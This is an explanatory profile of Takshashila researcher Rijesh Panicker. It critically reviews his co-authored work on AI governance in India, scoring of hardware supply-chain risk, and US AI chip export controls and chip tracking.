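# Rijesh Panicker: career and work at the Takshashila Institution

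## His role, career and publication record

Rijesh Panicker is a technology-policy researcher and a Fellow with the High-Tech Geopolitics programme at the Takshashila Institution, a public policy think tank and school in Bengaluru, India. Since 2023 he has written, nearly always with colleagues, about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence, about US export controls on AI chips and about India's AI policy.

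According to his short staff page at the Takshashila Institution, Rijesh Panicker works on the evolution of quantum technologies and the geopolitics around them. He is also interested in open-source technology and in applying insights from different disciplines to public policy. Takshashila's public profiles of him do not give his education, his earlier employment or the date he joined. He had joined by November 2023, when a paper on AI governance listed him and his four co-authors as researchers working with the programme.

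Takshashila describes itself as an independent centre for research and education in public policy. Nitin Pai, its director, founded it with Narayan Ramachandran, a former Morgan Stanley fund manager. Besides high technology, its researchers cover economic policy, geostrategy, military technology, biology and satellite data. Its school sells courses to working professionals, including a 12-week graduate certificate and a 48-week postgraduate programme. The institution also produces a daily podcast, *All Things Policy*. Much of what its researchers publish is short and aimed at officials and newspaper readers.

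The High-Tech Geopolitics programme studies the politics of technology between states, openly from the standpoint of India's national interest. Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page lists five areas of work: artificial intelligence, semiconductors, strategic minerals, open technology, and advanced computing, which includes quantum computing. Pranay Kotasthane, Takshashila's deputy director, chairs the programme. Panicker's profile would put him under advanced computing, but in November 2026 the institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page also listed him in its eight-person AI team, third after Kotasthane and Bharath Reddy.

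The team organises its work around what it calls the AI value chain, the stages of making and using AI: data, compute, models and applications. It is useful to separate the stages because a country can be strong in one and exposed in another. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers the model has learned), so that others can run and adapt it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, for example, but running it for millions of users still takes chips that another government may decide not to sell. The team says it prefers competitive markets and open technologies, and that preference recurs in Panicker's publications.

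### Publications and collaborators

Panicker's earliest dated publication is a 2023 paper on AI governance. The Takshashila Institution published its web version, *A Pathway to AI Governance*, in June 2024. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India lists all the paper's authors in its author note, *Bharath Reddy*. Two longer works came out in April 2025, one on the security of hardware supply chains and one comparing AI rules around the world. Panicker and Reddy previewed the comparison in *State of AI Governance*, on the institution's podcast All Things Policy, before it appeared. His most recent paper, on spreading AI use through India's economy, is dated 30 September 2026.

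| Date | Title | With | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *A Pathway to AI Governance* | Nitin Pai, Bharath Reddy, Satya Shoova Sahu, Sridhar Krishna | Takshashila discussion document |
| By April 2025 | *State of AI Governance* (podcast) | Bharath Reddy | *All Things Policy* |
| April 2025 | *Securing the Electronic Hardware Supply Chain* | Arindam Goswami, KPM Das | Takshashila paper |
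| April 2025 | *State of AI Governance, 2024* | Bharath Reddy, Sridhar Krishna, Arindam Goswami, Anwesha Sen, Adya Madhavan | Takshashila report |
| September 2026 | *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion* | Bharath Reddy | Takshashila publication |

He has also co-written shorter commentaries on US chip controls and on the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's AI funding programme. An older version of the page for the Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* credits one commentary to him, Reddy and Ashwin Prasad, who mainly studies space policy.

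Reddy co-wrote all of these papers except the one on hardware. He is an Associate Fellow who works on AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications, and he runs the institution's certificate course in technology and policy. Kotasthane chairs the programme but shares only one byline with Panicker.

Several of the others came to policy from industry. According to the July 2025 version of the Takshashila Institution's *Team Takshashila*, Krishna was until recently a managing director at the consultancy Accenture, where he worked on analytics and AI, and Goswami ran backend engineering at the streaming service SonyLIV. Das left the Indian Army in 2003 and is the national cybersecurity and trust officer at Cisco, the network equipment maker. Panicker has written so much jointly that it is rarely possible to say which argument is his own.

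### Comparing AI rules around the world

The broadest survey Panicker has co-written is *State of AI Governance, 2024* (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), intended as the first of an annual series. It compares the United States, the European Union, China and India on five criteria: transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal wellbeing, and the state's capacity to govern. Each received a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The six authors assigned the scores themselves and acknowledged some subjectivity, so their written reasons are more useful than the scores.

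In early 2025, the EU had the most comprehensive rules, which sorted AI systems by risk and set fines for prohibited uses of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. China required companies to file their algorithms and pass security assessments before launching a service, and it backed the industry with very large state investment. The US lost marks on transparency partly because President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to disclose information about them. India had rules or guidelines for AI in finance and health but none that applied generally, and it was putting over $1.2 billion into the IndiaAI Mission. There was a draft proposal for a technical secretariat to monitor AI risks, but it was unclear whether anyone would implement it.

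Reddy and colleagues then applied a similar method to eight companies: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Amazon, Accenture (Krishna's former employer) and Deloitte. They found no standard way of reporting on AI governance and could not tell how much outside scrutiny the companies actually accepted. Amazon and Mistral gave no details of who inside the company was responsible. The evidence is mostly the companies' own policy pages, so a firm that describes its safeguards well can outscore one that has better safeguards but says less about them. The survey includes some outside reporting, such as former OpenAI employees' concerns about safety practices there, but only for a few of the firms.

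The third part describes international gatherings as useful for airing concerns but weak, since most are non-binding. The executive summary and the overview of this part wrongly list the US and the EU as refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The later entry on the AI summits correctly lists the US and the UK.

The report ends with eleven predictions for the following year. The authors held four of them with high confidence, including that compute thresholds would stop being relevant. These thresholds are legal triggers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the US. They reasoned that smaller models were becoming more efficient, and that developers were getting more out of models by using more compute when the model answers, which a count of training operations doesn't include. This is a sound criticism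 of the thresholds, but the prediction was too strong as a forecast about the law, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which rely on the 10^25 figure, were due to start applying in August 2025, well within that year.

The authors also predicted with high confidence that Chinese and European developers would keep releasing open models as a route to strategic autonomy, meaning a country's ability to make its own choices without another country blocking them. That prediction has held up better, and in August 2026 Takshashila was still publishing on why China gives its models away. A third such prediction was that much of the computing capacity the IndiaAI Mission was subsidising would sit underused, because too few applicants would qualify and the paperwork would put off others.

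The authors treated the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips, as a current threat to India's supply. They also predicted, with moderate confidence, that the rule would not stop leading models from coming out of China. The US rescinded the rule in May 2025, about a month after the report came out, so that prediction was never properly tested.

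Takshashila continued the series without him. The second edition, *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, and four of its five authors were from the first team.

### Scoring the risk in hardware supply chains

The other April 2025 paper, the Takshashila Institution's *Securing the Electronic Hardware Supply Chain*, is more technical and has little to do with AI. In it, Goswami, Panicker and Das asked how India should decide which foreign electronics to trust. They objected to blanket rules based on country of origin, such as a 2020 order that required bidders from countries sharing a land border with India to register before competing for public contracts. They also objected to the confusing split of responsibility among agencies. A telecom operator must buy approved products from approved suppliers, while a bank installing the same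 product falls under different rules, and no single body has authority over both.

Their alternative starts with how critical the sector is and how vulnerable the product is. A vulnerable product in a critical sector deserves the most attention, and a safe product in an unimportant sector can be left alone. A passive component of any origin might be acceptable even in a critical system if a trusted body has tested it.

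The authors then turned this into a score:

- Harm prevented = probability of a breach × impact of a breach.
- Strategic importance = a weighted average of national impact, difficulty of replacement, vulnerability to exploitation and geopolitical implications.
- Final score = harm prevented ÷ cost of implementation × strategic importance.

A low final score means no restrictions. Higher scores lead to voluntary certification, then mandatory checks with a list of approved suppliers, and finally outright exclusion of high-risk countries or firms. In the paper's example, a defence communications system has a 40% chance of a breach and an average impact of 0.825, which gives a harm-prevented score of 0.33.

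They did not calculate a final score for the example, and doing so exposes some problems. If the system's strategic importance is 0.9 and the policy's cost is 0.5 on the same kind of scale, the final score is 0.594, which falls in a gap between the "medium" band, which ends at 0.5, and the "high" band, which starts at 0.6. If the cost is 0.2 instead, the score is nearly 1.5, though the scale is supposed to stop at 1.

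Those faults are easy to fix. A more serious one is that "harm prevented" is really the harm expected from a breach. The formula doesn't measure how much of that harm a policy would stop, so a useless restriction gets the same credit as an effective one. The formula is also somewhat circular, because the score is supposed to help the government choose a policy, but the cost depends on which policy it is considering. A ministry could get around this by scoring several policies and comparing them, but it would still need to estimate how well each one works.

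Goswami, Panicker and Das presented the equations as suggestions and thought the questions behind them mattered more. That seems right, because the questions (how long is the supply chain, can someone reprogram the part remotely, how hard would it be to replace?) would improve on a simple country ban even if nobody calculated a score. Das's employer sells network hardware, so it has a commercial interest in how governments write such rules.

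### Quantum technologies

None of the publications in the table is about quantum technology, which is odd given how Takshashila describes Panicker's specialism. The closest is the hardware paper, which lists research and standards work on post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers) among the signs of a trustworthy product.

The programme has a quantum strand, and its web page promotes the study *Building India's Quantum Ecosystem*. Takshashila lists no authors for the study there, so it cannot count as evidence of Panicker's views. His documented positions are on AI and the hardware it runs on.

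## The 2023 paper on AI governance

In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, a Takshashila Institution paper from November 2023, Panicker and his four co-authors began by arguing that governments' focus on ethics and safety that year was crowding out the more immediate question of how to govern a fast-moving industry. They wanted countries to judge AI policy by the national interest as well. They also worried that if a few companies kept control of the market, poorer countries might never get the gains in health, education and public services that AI could bring.

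Panicker and his co-authors included human flourishing, democracy, a stable global order, competition and environmental sustainability in the national interest. They didn't rank these, but they based their recommendations mainly on competition. A company is vertically integrated if it controls more than one of the four stages of making and using AI. Google controls all four, with its own chips, data, cloud service, models and products. A start-up is in a weak position if it has to buy data or computing from a company that also sells a rival product.

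The authors then discussed the paper at a roundtable with twelve participants, and the Takshashila Institution published a revised version on 13 June 2024. In it, the authors backed away from some of their proposals, but the institution's web page still has the 2023 wording of the main text.

### Data

Large technology companies collect personal data in exchange for free services and keep it to themselves. GitHub has its users' code, for example, and search companies have an index of the web. The authors cited estimates that high-quality text for training language models would run out by 2027, which would make this private data even more valuable.

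The paper proposed a data marketplace in which individuals would own the data they generate, and any company that acquired, used or sold it would need their explicit permission. The proposal was based on India's Account Aggregator system, which lets people consent to sharing their records between banks, insurers and other financial firms. That system implements a broader government design called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). The paper proposed a similar system for health, telecoms and streaming data. People could also move their data between services, and each dataset would come with a record of its origin and of the models that used it.

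Individuals probably couldn't bargain in such a market. One person's data adds almost nothing to a large model, so a company can do without any particular seller, and most people will click "agree" rather than lose a service. The paper acknowledges that the sellers are weak, citing economists who compare the current situation to a market with a single buyer, in which the sellers don't know what their goods are worth. But giving people ownership doesn't produce more buyers. Collective ownership, which the paper suggests for data about dealings between many people, could help if an organization negotiated for millions of users. The paper doesn't develop the idea, and its example, New York City requiring Uber and Lyft to disclose trip data, is closer to a reporting rule than to ownership.

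Requiring permission for personal data is also in tension with what they wrote about copyright. They warned that if writers and artists won their lawsuits against AI companies, training data would become scarcer or more expensive, which would favour companies with large private stores of data. A permission requirement could easily have the same effect, since Google already has users it can ask and a start-up does not.

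The Takshashila Institution's 2023 paper said users would be able to opt out of having their data used for training. The 2024 revision dropped this claim and said DEPA's design was not suited to training AI models, only to inference, which means using a model that has already been trained. It also acknowledged that the system would not stop firms from carrying on as before. The marketplace could still help a new lender or health app compete, but it would do little about companies training models on data that nobody else can get.

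The call for representative public datasets is sounder. Race, sex and lifestyle affect how likely people are to have a disease, so a diagnostic model trained on one population may do badly on another. Under the proposal, governments would fund datasets that both researchers and companies could use. The proposal was expanded in 2024 to include the archives of India's state broadcasters, which hold recordings in many languages. A new public body would set common data standards, audit government agencies and enforce compliance. Roundtable participants warned that cleaning the data, training staff and agreeing on what to collect would all take a lot of work.

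The obvious objection to opening up government records is privacy. The 2024 proposal addressed this by limiting the new body to non-personal data and anonymised data with minimal privacy risk. Whether that is enough depends on how well agencies anonymise the data, because someone's age, village and rare illness may together identify them.

### Compute

Indian AI companies mostly rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These providers also sell AI models and applications, so they compete with their own customers and can disadvantage them, for instance by charging high fees to move data to another provider. A foreign government could also compel the providers to hand over Indian data. Nvidia had 91.4% of the market for enterprise graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. The paper attributes this largely to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, which developers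 had already learned and could not easily leave.

The authors wanted a competitive cloud market, some domestic capacity, and state-backed computing that would serve military and government work but also be open to companies and universities. They suggested that India use the size of its market to negotiate better terms with foreign providers, and that it help Indian ones with tax breaks, subsidies and preferential procurement. They judged that making training chips in India would take immense spending over a long period, but that simpler chips for running trained models were within reach.

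For the cloud market, they proposed light regulation, with an industry-led body setting and enforcing codes of conduct. This is an odd remedy for a concentrated market, because the biggest providers would have the most staff to put into such a body and the strongest reasons to write rules that suit them. Elsewhere in the paper, they warned against this kind of regulatory capture. They defended light regulation on the grounds that people were still working out what the technology could do, which is a reason to have few rules but not to let the industry write them.

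India's competition regulator seems better suited to the job. In *Building the Yard*, an article based on the paper, Reddy (2024) called on the regulator to watch for restrictive contracts and unfair pricing. Reddy was not concerned by the three largest providers' 65% share of the world market, as long as they didn't use it to hold back competition at other stages.

The authors considered a public supercomputer on which start-ups could rent time, but they had doubts because the best chips were in short supply and competitors might have faster ones by the time India had bought enough. By June 2024 they favoured a modest domestic computing capacity for small, specialised models. They noted that India had no reliable measure of its existing capacity and no accurate forecast of demand, which makes it hard to say how large the domestic capacity should be.

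They also looked at Open Cloud Compute, a project launched in May 2024 to join small data centres into a single marketplace. They liked it as a way to weaken the large providers, but thought it could end up like UPI, India's instant payments network, where one organisation sets the rules and a few large apps still dominate.

### Models

India's main weakness at this stage is research. The paper cited a finding that more than 80% of India's top-tier AI researchers leave the country, and put India's research spending at 0.64% of GDP, against 2.4% in China. India has plenty of engineers, but they help more with building applications than with building models. The paper argued for a competitive market offering everything from proprietary to fully open models. It also called for more research funding, centres of excellence and regular government grants for important open-source AI projects, including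 foreign ones.

The 2023 paper treats openness as a matter of degree, using researcher Irene Solaiman's six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, with hosted and downloadable models in between. According to the paper, fully open models matter most for research, because other people can reproduce the results and don't depend on a company's decisions, while a hosted or downloadable model would do for most commercial uses. The paper also argues that companies have their own reasons for openness, and that Meta released its Llama model partly to own the ecosystem in which other developers build.

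The serious objection to fully open models is misuse. Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see what they do with it. The 2023 paper concedes that controls on misuse would be harder to enforce with such models, then goes straight on to the benefits. *India's AI Gambit*, published by the Indian security think tank NatStrat, treats the danger as a matter of national security. It cites models that have shown a propensity to synthesise chemical and biological weapons, and others that can undermine cyber security.

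One could accept both positions by funding open models freely in areas such as translation and medical imaging, and testing the most capable general-purpose models before paying for their release. This would be broadly consistent with the paper, but the authors didn't propose it. They later became more cautious about the economics. In 2023 they wrote that the benefits of open-source grants would "greatly outweigh the costs", and in 2024 only that the benefits could justify the investment.

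### Applications

The paper predicted that the market would largely take care of applications if governments dealt with the problems at the other stages. It still identified dangers in applications, including biased decisions about jobs and credit, state surveillance, and disinformation. It recommended a risk-based approach, with caution where the stakes are high and freedom to experiment elsewhere. As a guide, it recommended the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, a voluntary method for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system.

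But competition mostly protects people who can choose. If a faulty government system wrongly stops someone's pension, that person can't switch to another government. Panicker and his co-authors also had some of their highest hopes for AI in public services. In 2024 they drew on the economists Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, who argue that states struggle most with work that combines many transactions, official discretion, high stakes for individuals and some secrecy. Panicker and his co-authors thought AI could ease the problems of volume and discretion. But the stakes would be just as high, and a system that officials can't explain might make the secrecy worse.

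The paper ends with a list of open questions, including what governments should consider before using AI in public services. Another touches on India's need for low-skilled jobs. These questions are hard and it is fair to leave them open, but the paper is therefore least developed where AI would affect most Indians directly.

### An example: screening for oral cancer

The revised paper mentions using AI to screen for oral cancer among people who can't afford screening, a use that came up at the roundtable. The example takes up only a couple of sentences, but it is a good test of how the paper's four stages fit together.

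A developer would first need many images of mouths with confirmed diagnoses. Participants at the roundtable said health AI relied on public datasets from the US or UK, which might not be relevant to Indians. A tool trained on British patients could miss damage that is common among people who chew tobacco, for example. Under the paper's proposals, the government would fund an Indian dataset, and the new data body would make sure hospitals recorded cases in the same way. The data marketplace would help little with training, though a patient could use it to send old medical records to the clinic.

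Compute is the easy part for the developer, because a model that does one narrow task with images is small. The developer could rent what training requires, and the finished tool might run on a phone in a village clinic with no connection to a foreign cloud. The 2023 paper favours small, specialised models, which makes a lot of sense here.

A public grant would then fund an open model, because the patients can't pay for one. State health departments could adapt it without buying a licence, and outside researchers could check it. The risk of misuse is low because a cancer classifier has little criminal use.

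At the application stage, a process like NIST's would push the developer to measure errors for different groups of patients and plan for what happens after a positive result. But the paper proposes no rule on whether the developer, the clinic or the health department would be responsible if the tool cleared a man who has cancer. It also doesn't specify who must approve the tool before clinics use it, or whether a patient it clears has a right to see a doctor anyway.

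### AI risk and regulation

The paper treats the risks from advanced AI briefly and dismissively. A box headed "AI Hype and Doomerism" says that Silicon Valley figures, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, were calling for regulation by "hyping speculative existential threats". It contrasts this with the view of other experts that the real, more immediate risks were concentrated market power and a lack of accountability.

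They returned to the subject when discussing the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. They sided with the book project *AI Snake Oil*, whose writers thought the letter exaggerated hypothetical risks and ignored people's over-reliance on inaccurate tools, the centralisation of power and near-term security problems.

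Three months earlier, co-author Pai had made a similar case in *How To Govern The AI Industry Must Be Accorded High Priority* (2023), comparing the big AI companies to established telecoms firms that once spread fear to keep out new entrants. The column presents only Pai's views, but the same suspicion appears throughout the joint paper.

The suspicion is reasonable for licensing, which executives at Microsoft and OpenAI were then asking for, because a large company can easily afford a licence that can put a small one out of business. But a company's motives for warning about a danger don't tell us whether the danger is real, and the paper gives no argument that it isn't. The theory also fits the open letter badly, because a pause above the level of GPT-4 would have stopped the leader and left everyone else free to catch up.

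The gap is more noticeable in the 2024 revision. It says that a state might need far more computing power if there were clear geopolitical advantages to building artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The revision therefore treats such AI as a possible source of strategic advantage, but it doesn't discuss whether the state that built it could control it.

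The paper also did not propose testing powerful models before release, reporting serious incidents or compensating people whom AI systems harm. It left open whether countries should harmonise their AI rules, and it gave no estimate of what its programme would cost.

### India's approach since the paper

In April 2023 the Indian government said it was not planning an AI law, a position that Mohanty and Sahu (2024) trace in their survey of the Indian debate. (This is Shatakratu Sahu, not Panicker's co-author.) But on 1 March 2024 the IT ministry told online platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to the public. It later withdrew the notice. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of agility.

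An Indian government subcommittee produced a report on AI governance in January 2025. The IT ministry took public comments on it until 27 February, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Report on AI governance guidelines* (2025). In *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, Sridhar (2025) thought that several of the subcommittee's recommendations might depart from the loose approach people expected of India if the government acted on them.

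The final India AI Governance Guidelines, released in November 2025, adopted the looser approach. The government's summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes a framework of seven principles that puts innovation ahead of restraint. It also lists recommended new institutions, including an AI Governance Group and an AI Safety Institute. Most of this is close to what Panicker and his co-authors wanted, although they hadn't asked for a safety institute.

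The guidelines are not law. Rahul Matthan (2025), a member of the drafting committee, wrote in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that they were recommendations and that it was up to the government to decide what to do with them. He had also taken part in the roundtable on the Takshashila paper. The authors therefore had contact with at least one person who helped write the guidelines, but this doesn't show that they influenced the guidelines.

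International discussion has moved in the same direction. The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, concentrated on existential risks. Bhatt (2026) explains in *From Safety to Impact* that the emphasis had shifted to adoption and development by the time India hosted the summit in 2026.

Rules for particular sectors have begun to appear too. In June 2026 the Takshashila Institution published Reddy's advice on draft regulations for using AI in courts, the kind of high-stakes public use that the 2023 paper had left as a question. On market concentration, India is working on new competition rules for AI and other technology markets. Abhineet Nayyar of the research group IT for Change warns, in an article listed on his ProMarket page, that these rules may be based on outdated ideas.

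## US chip export controls, 2025

In the 2023 paper, Panicker and his co-authors worried mainly about a few foreign companies controlling India's supply of computing power. By early 2025, the US government looked like a bigger threat to that supply. On 13 January, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration rescinded it a few days before it was due to take effect on 15 May.

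Panicker's main piece on US chip export controls is *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, written with Reddy, Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad and published by the Takshashila Institution on 20 May 2025. *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, which he wrote with Prasad and Reddy for the newspaper *The Hindu* that June, makes a shorter version of the case. An episode of *All Things Policy* also covered the subject.

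### How the framework would have worked

The US and 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan, were in the first tier and could buy unlimited chips. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, were in the third tier and could buy none. India was in the second tier with most other countries, and its buyers would have faced quotas and security conditions. The framework also restricted exports of the weights of some closed models.

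In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, Takshashila researchers Sahu and Rao (2025) found four ways for an Indian company to get chips under the rules. They measured the limits in equivalents of the H100, a popular Nvidia AI chip. The US based the quotas on total processing power, so a company could buy only half as many chips if each was twice as powerful.

| Route | Limit in H100 equivalents | Conditions |
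|---|---|---|
| National validated end user | Per company: 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026, 320,000 by 2027 | US approval, strict security, no reliance on Chinese suppliers |
| One-time licences | 50,000 for the whole country until 2027, or 100,000 with a US–India agreement | First come, first served |
| Small-order exemption | 1,700 per company per year | Not for frontier AI development |
| General validated end user | Unclear | A 2007 scheme that might no longer be relevant to India |

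These were large numbers for India. The IndiaAI Mission was then aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 chips nationwide, and the world's largest publicly known AI cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000 H100s. But Sahu and Rao thought that the US was unlikely to approve any Indian company for the first route without assurances from the Indian government, and that smaller data centre operators might struggle to meet the American cybersecurity standard.

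Reddy and colleagues accepted that the quotas were far above demand and that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. They were concerned about the effect on talent, investment and strategic autonomy. Many multinationals run Global Capability Centres in India, offices that do engineering and other skilled work for the parent company. If those offices risked hitting a national quota or had to wait for a licence, companies could put their most advanced work in a first-tier country, and engineers and investment would follow.

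That is plausible for data centres, which need the chips on site, but less convincing for talent, because an engineer in Bengaluru can use chips in Virginia. The framework never took effect, so there is no evidence either way. After the repeal, the authors also questioned whether the Indian government still needed to focus so much on buying chips itself.

### Too many goals, and allies as followers

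The analysis takes its first objection from Kotasthane, who had argued that the framework broke Tinbergen's rule, the economic principle that each policy target needs its own instrument. The US was using export controls to stay ahead in AI, manage security risks, let American companies keep selling abroad and pursue its foreign policy. Some of these goals conflict, since withholding chips from a doubtful buyer means losing a sale. But the framework had more than one instrument, including quotas to limit volume and security standards to prevent theft, so the rule supports the criticism less than it first appears to.

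The authors also expected the paperwork to overwhelm both the industry and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls. They cited Nvidia's complaint that the rule would hurt American competitiveness without improving security, though Nvidia itself stood to lose a lot of sales.

Their diplomatic objection was that the US was treating friendly countries as followers rather than partners. They expected those countries to respond by building their own computing capacity, adopting open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, or moving closer to one of two rival blocs. The Trump administration similarly justified the repeal by saying that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Sahu and Rao, however, had argued that Indian companies that accepted the American terms would become so tied to American technology that switching to Huawei's would be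 impractical. Both could have happened, to different companies, and it isn't obvious that the US would have lost influence overall.

The worry about autonomy looked much stronger a year later. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to ThePrint's *Days after launch, Anthropic flagship AI models pulled off after US order* (2026). The US lifted the order on 30 June (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). An Indian company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for more than two weeks, whatever India's relations with Washington, while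 a downloaded open-weight model would have kept running.

### Evasion

Reddy and colleagues argued that Chinese buyers were getting around the controls. Malaysia's imports of AI chips and other computer parts had risen sharply after the restrictions began, and Chinese companies were reportedly the main clients of the data centres there.

This is evidence that the older controls leaked, but it is a poor argument against the framework. If a ban covers only China, buyers can go through a third country, and quotas on countries like Malaysia were a way to close that route. When it announced the repeal, the Commerce Department promised new controls on countries with a history of diverting chips, according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*. But nearly a year later the US still hadn't settled on a replacement for the framework, as Kotasthane noted in the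 Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the biggest AI supercomputers of early 2026, but it is probably far fewer than Chinese companies would have bought legally.

### DeepSeek

Much of the case against chip controls rests on DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. Reddy and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 on a fraction of the computing power behind OpenAI's best models, and that constraints had led to better algorithms and designs. For example, the H800 chips DeepSeek could legally buy communicated slowly with each other. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that traffic,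 according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Reddy and colleagues still thought computing power mattered, but they concluded that controls on chips alone would not hold back AI.

But they also cited a US congressional committee that accused DeepSeek of using restricted Nvidia chips. The committee also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning. If the committee was right, R1 depended on American chips and perhaps American models, and its success is better evidence that enforcement was weak than that chips don't matter. The Takshashila Institution (2026) reported that the committee later found Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. Sahu and Rao mentioned reports that DeepSeek had used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s for R1, which would have required a large budget.

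Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, told Congress that there was some merit in the claim that the controls had failed, but he rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced chips to be unnecessary. Efficiency doesn't remove the advantage of having more chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips could use them too and still be ahead.

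Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China helped Chinese companies make up for a lack of computing power when training frontier models, which implies that the shortage had held them back.

Reddy and colleagues also argued that "massive step changes in intelligence or reasoning have not happened" in the preceding months, and that the industry was turning to agents, models that carry out tasks. They were right about agents, but their remark about step changes looked wrong by April 2026. By then Anthropic had delayed the public release of its Mythos model because it was so good at cyberattacks, and American companies were using the delay to patch their software.

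The authors expected the shift to agents to make export controls matter less, because running a model requires less advanced chips than training one. But agents that work for hours on behalf of millions of users need an enormous number of chips, and one of China's problems is getting enough of them.

In 2025 the committee estimated that China was about three months behind the United States in AI. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese but still some months behind the best closed ones, and the leading American companies had stronger models they hadn't released. Years of controls had not produced a wide gap, which mostly supports the authors' argument. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how close Chinese companies would be with unlimited chips. A lag of a few months also matters more when a new model can find thousands of unpatched software flaws.

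### China's own chips

The authors argued that, in the long term, export controls push China to stop depending on American technology. They estimated that Chinese chips were one or two generations behind. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were roughly six to eight times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910B, at 2,250 trillion calculations per second (teraflops) against 280 to 400 trillion. The authors thought strong state support might narrow the gap. They also pointed to China's adoption of RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, which reduces the need for licences from Intel or Arm.

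Those figures compare individual chips and don't account for how many Huawei can get. The controls have probably had the most effect on supply. ICLE cites an assessment that the controls limited SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to tens of thousands of wafers a month on its 7-nanometre process, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands.

Over the next year and a half, the US repeatedly reversed its chip export policy, which tested the argument about self-reliance. Kotasthane's 2026 brief lists the reversals. In April 2025 the US banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules, and in July it allowed them again. China then told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the H20, citing possible backdoors. In January 2026 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much better H200, with a 25% surcharge going to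 the US government.

China was therefore turning away chips that the US was willing to sell, which fits what the authors expected. Tang and Tran likewise found that H200 sales did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own chips. This could mean that the controls set off a drive for self-reliance that the US can no longer stop, or that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, in which case the controls did the US little harm in this respect.

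### Tracking chips and limiting their use

In *The Hindu*, Prasad and colleagues warned that controls on AI were likely to persist in other forms. They described the repeal as a change in tactics but not in strategy, according to a summary in Vajiram IAS's *Fathoming America's Plan to Manage AI Proliferation* (2025).

The Chip Security Act, a bill put before Congress in May 2025, would make sellers of advanced AI chips build in a way to check where each chip is, and report any that someone had diverted or tampered with. Reddy and colleagues doubted that this was technically feasible and expected it to make chips more complex and expensive. They also objected that it would raise privacy concerns and compromise the autonomy of countries friendly to the US.

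The doubt about feasibility now looks wrong. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites Foster's interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Foster said they never put this in writing.

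One method is to send a signal from the chip to a trusted server and time the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 km away. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that the method still has serious limitations. He thought stopping all smuggling would be impossible, and that the aim was to disrupt large operations and make smuggling more expensive. That determined smugglers will find a way around tracking is therefore a weak objection to it.

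The privacy concern depends on the method used to locate the chip. Timing a signal gives a rough location without revealing what the chip is computing. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 also let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections.

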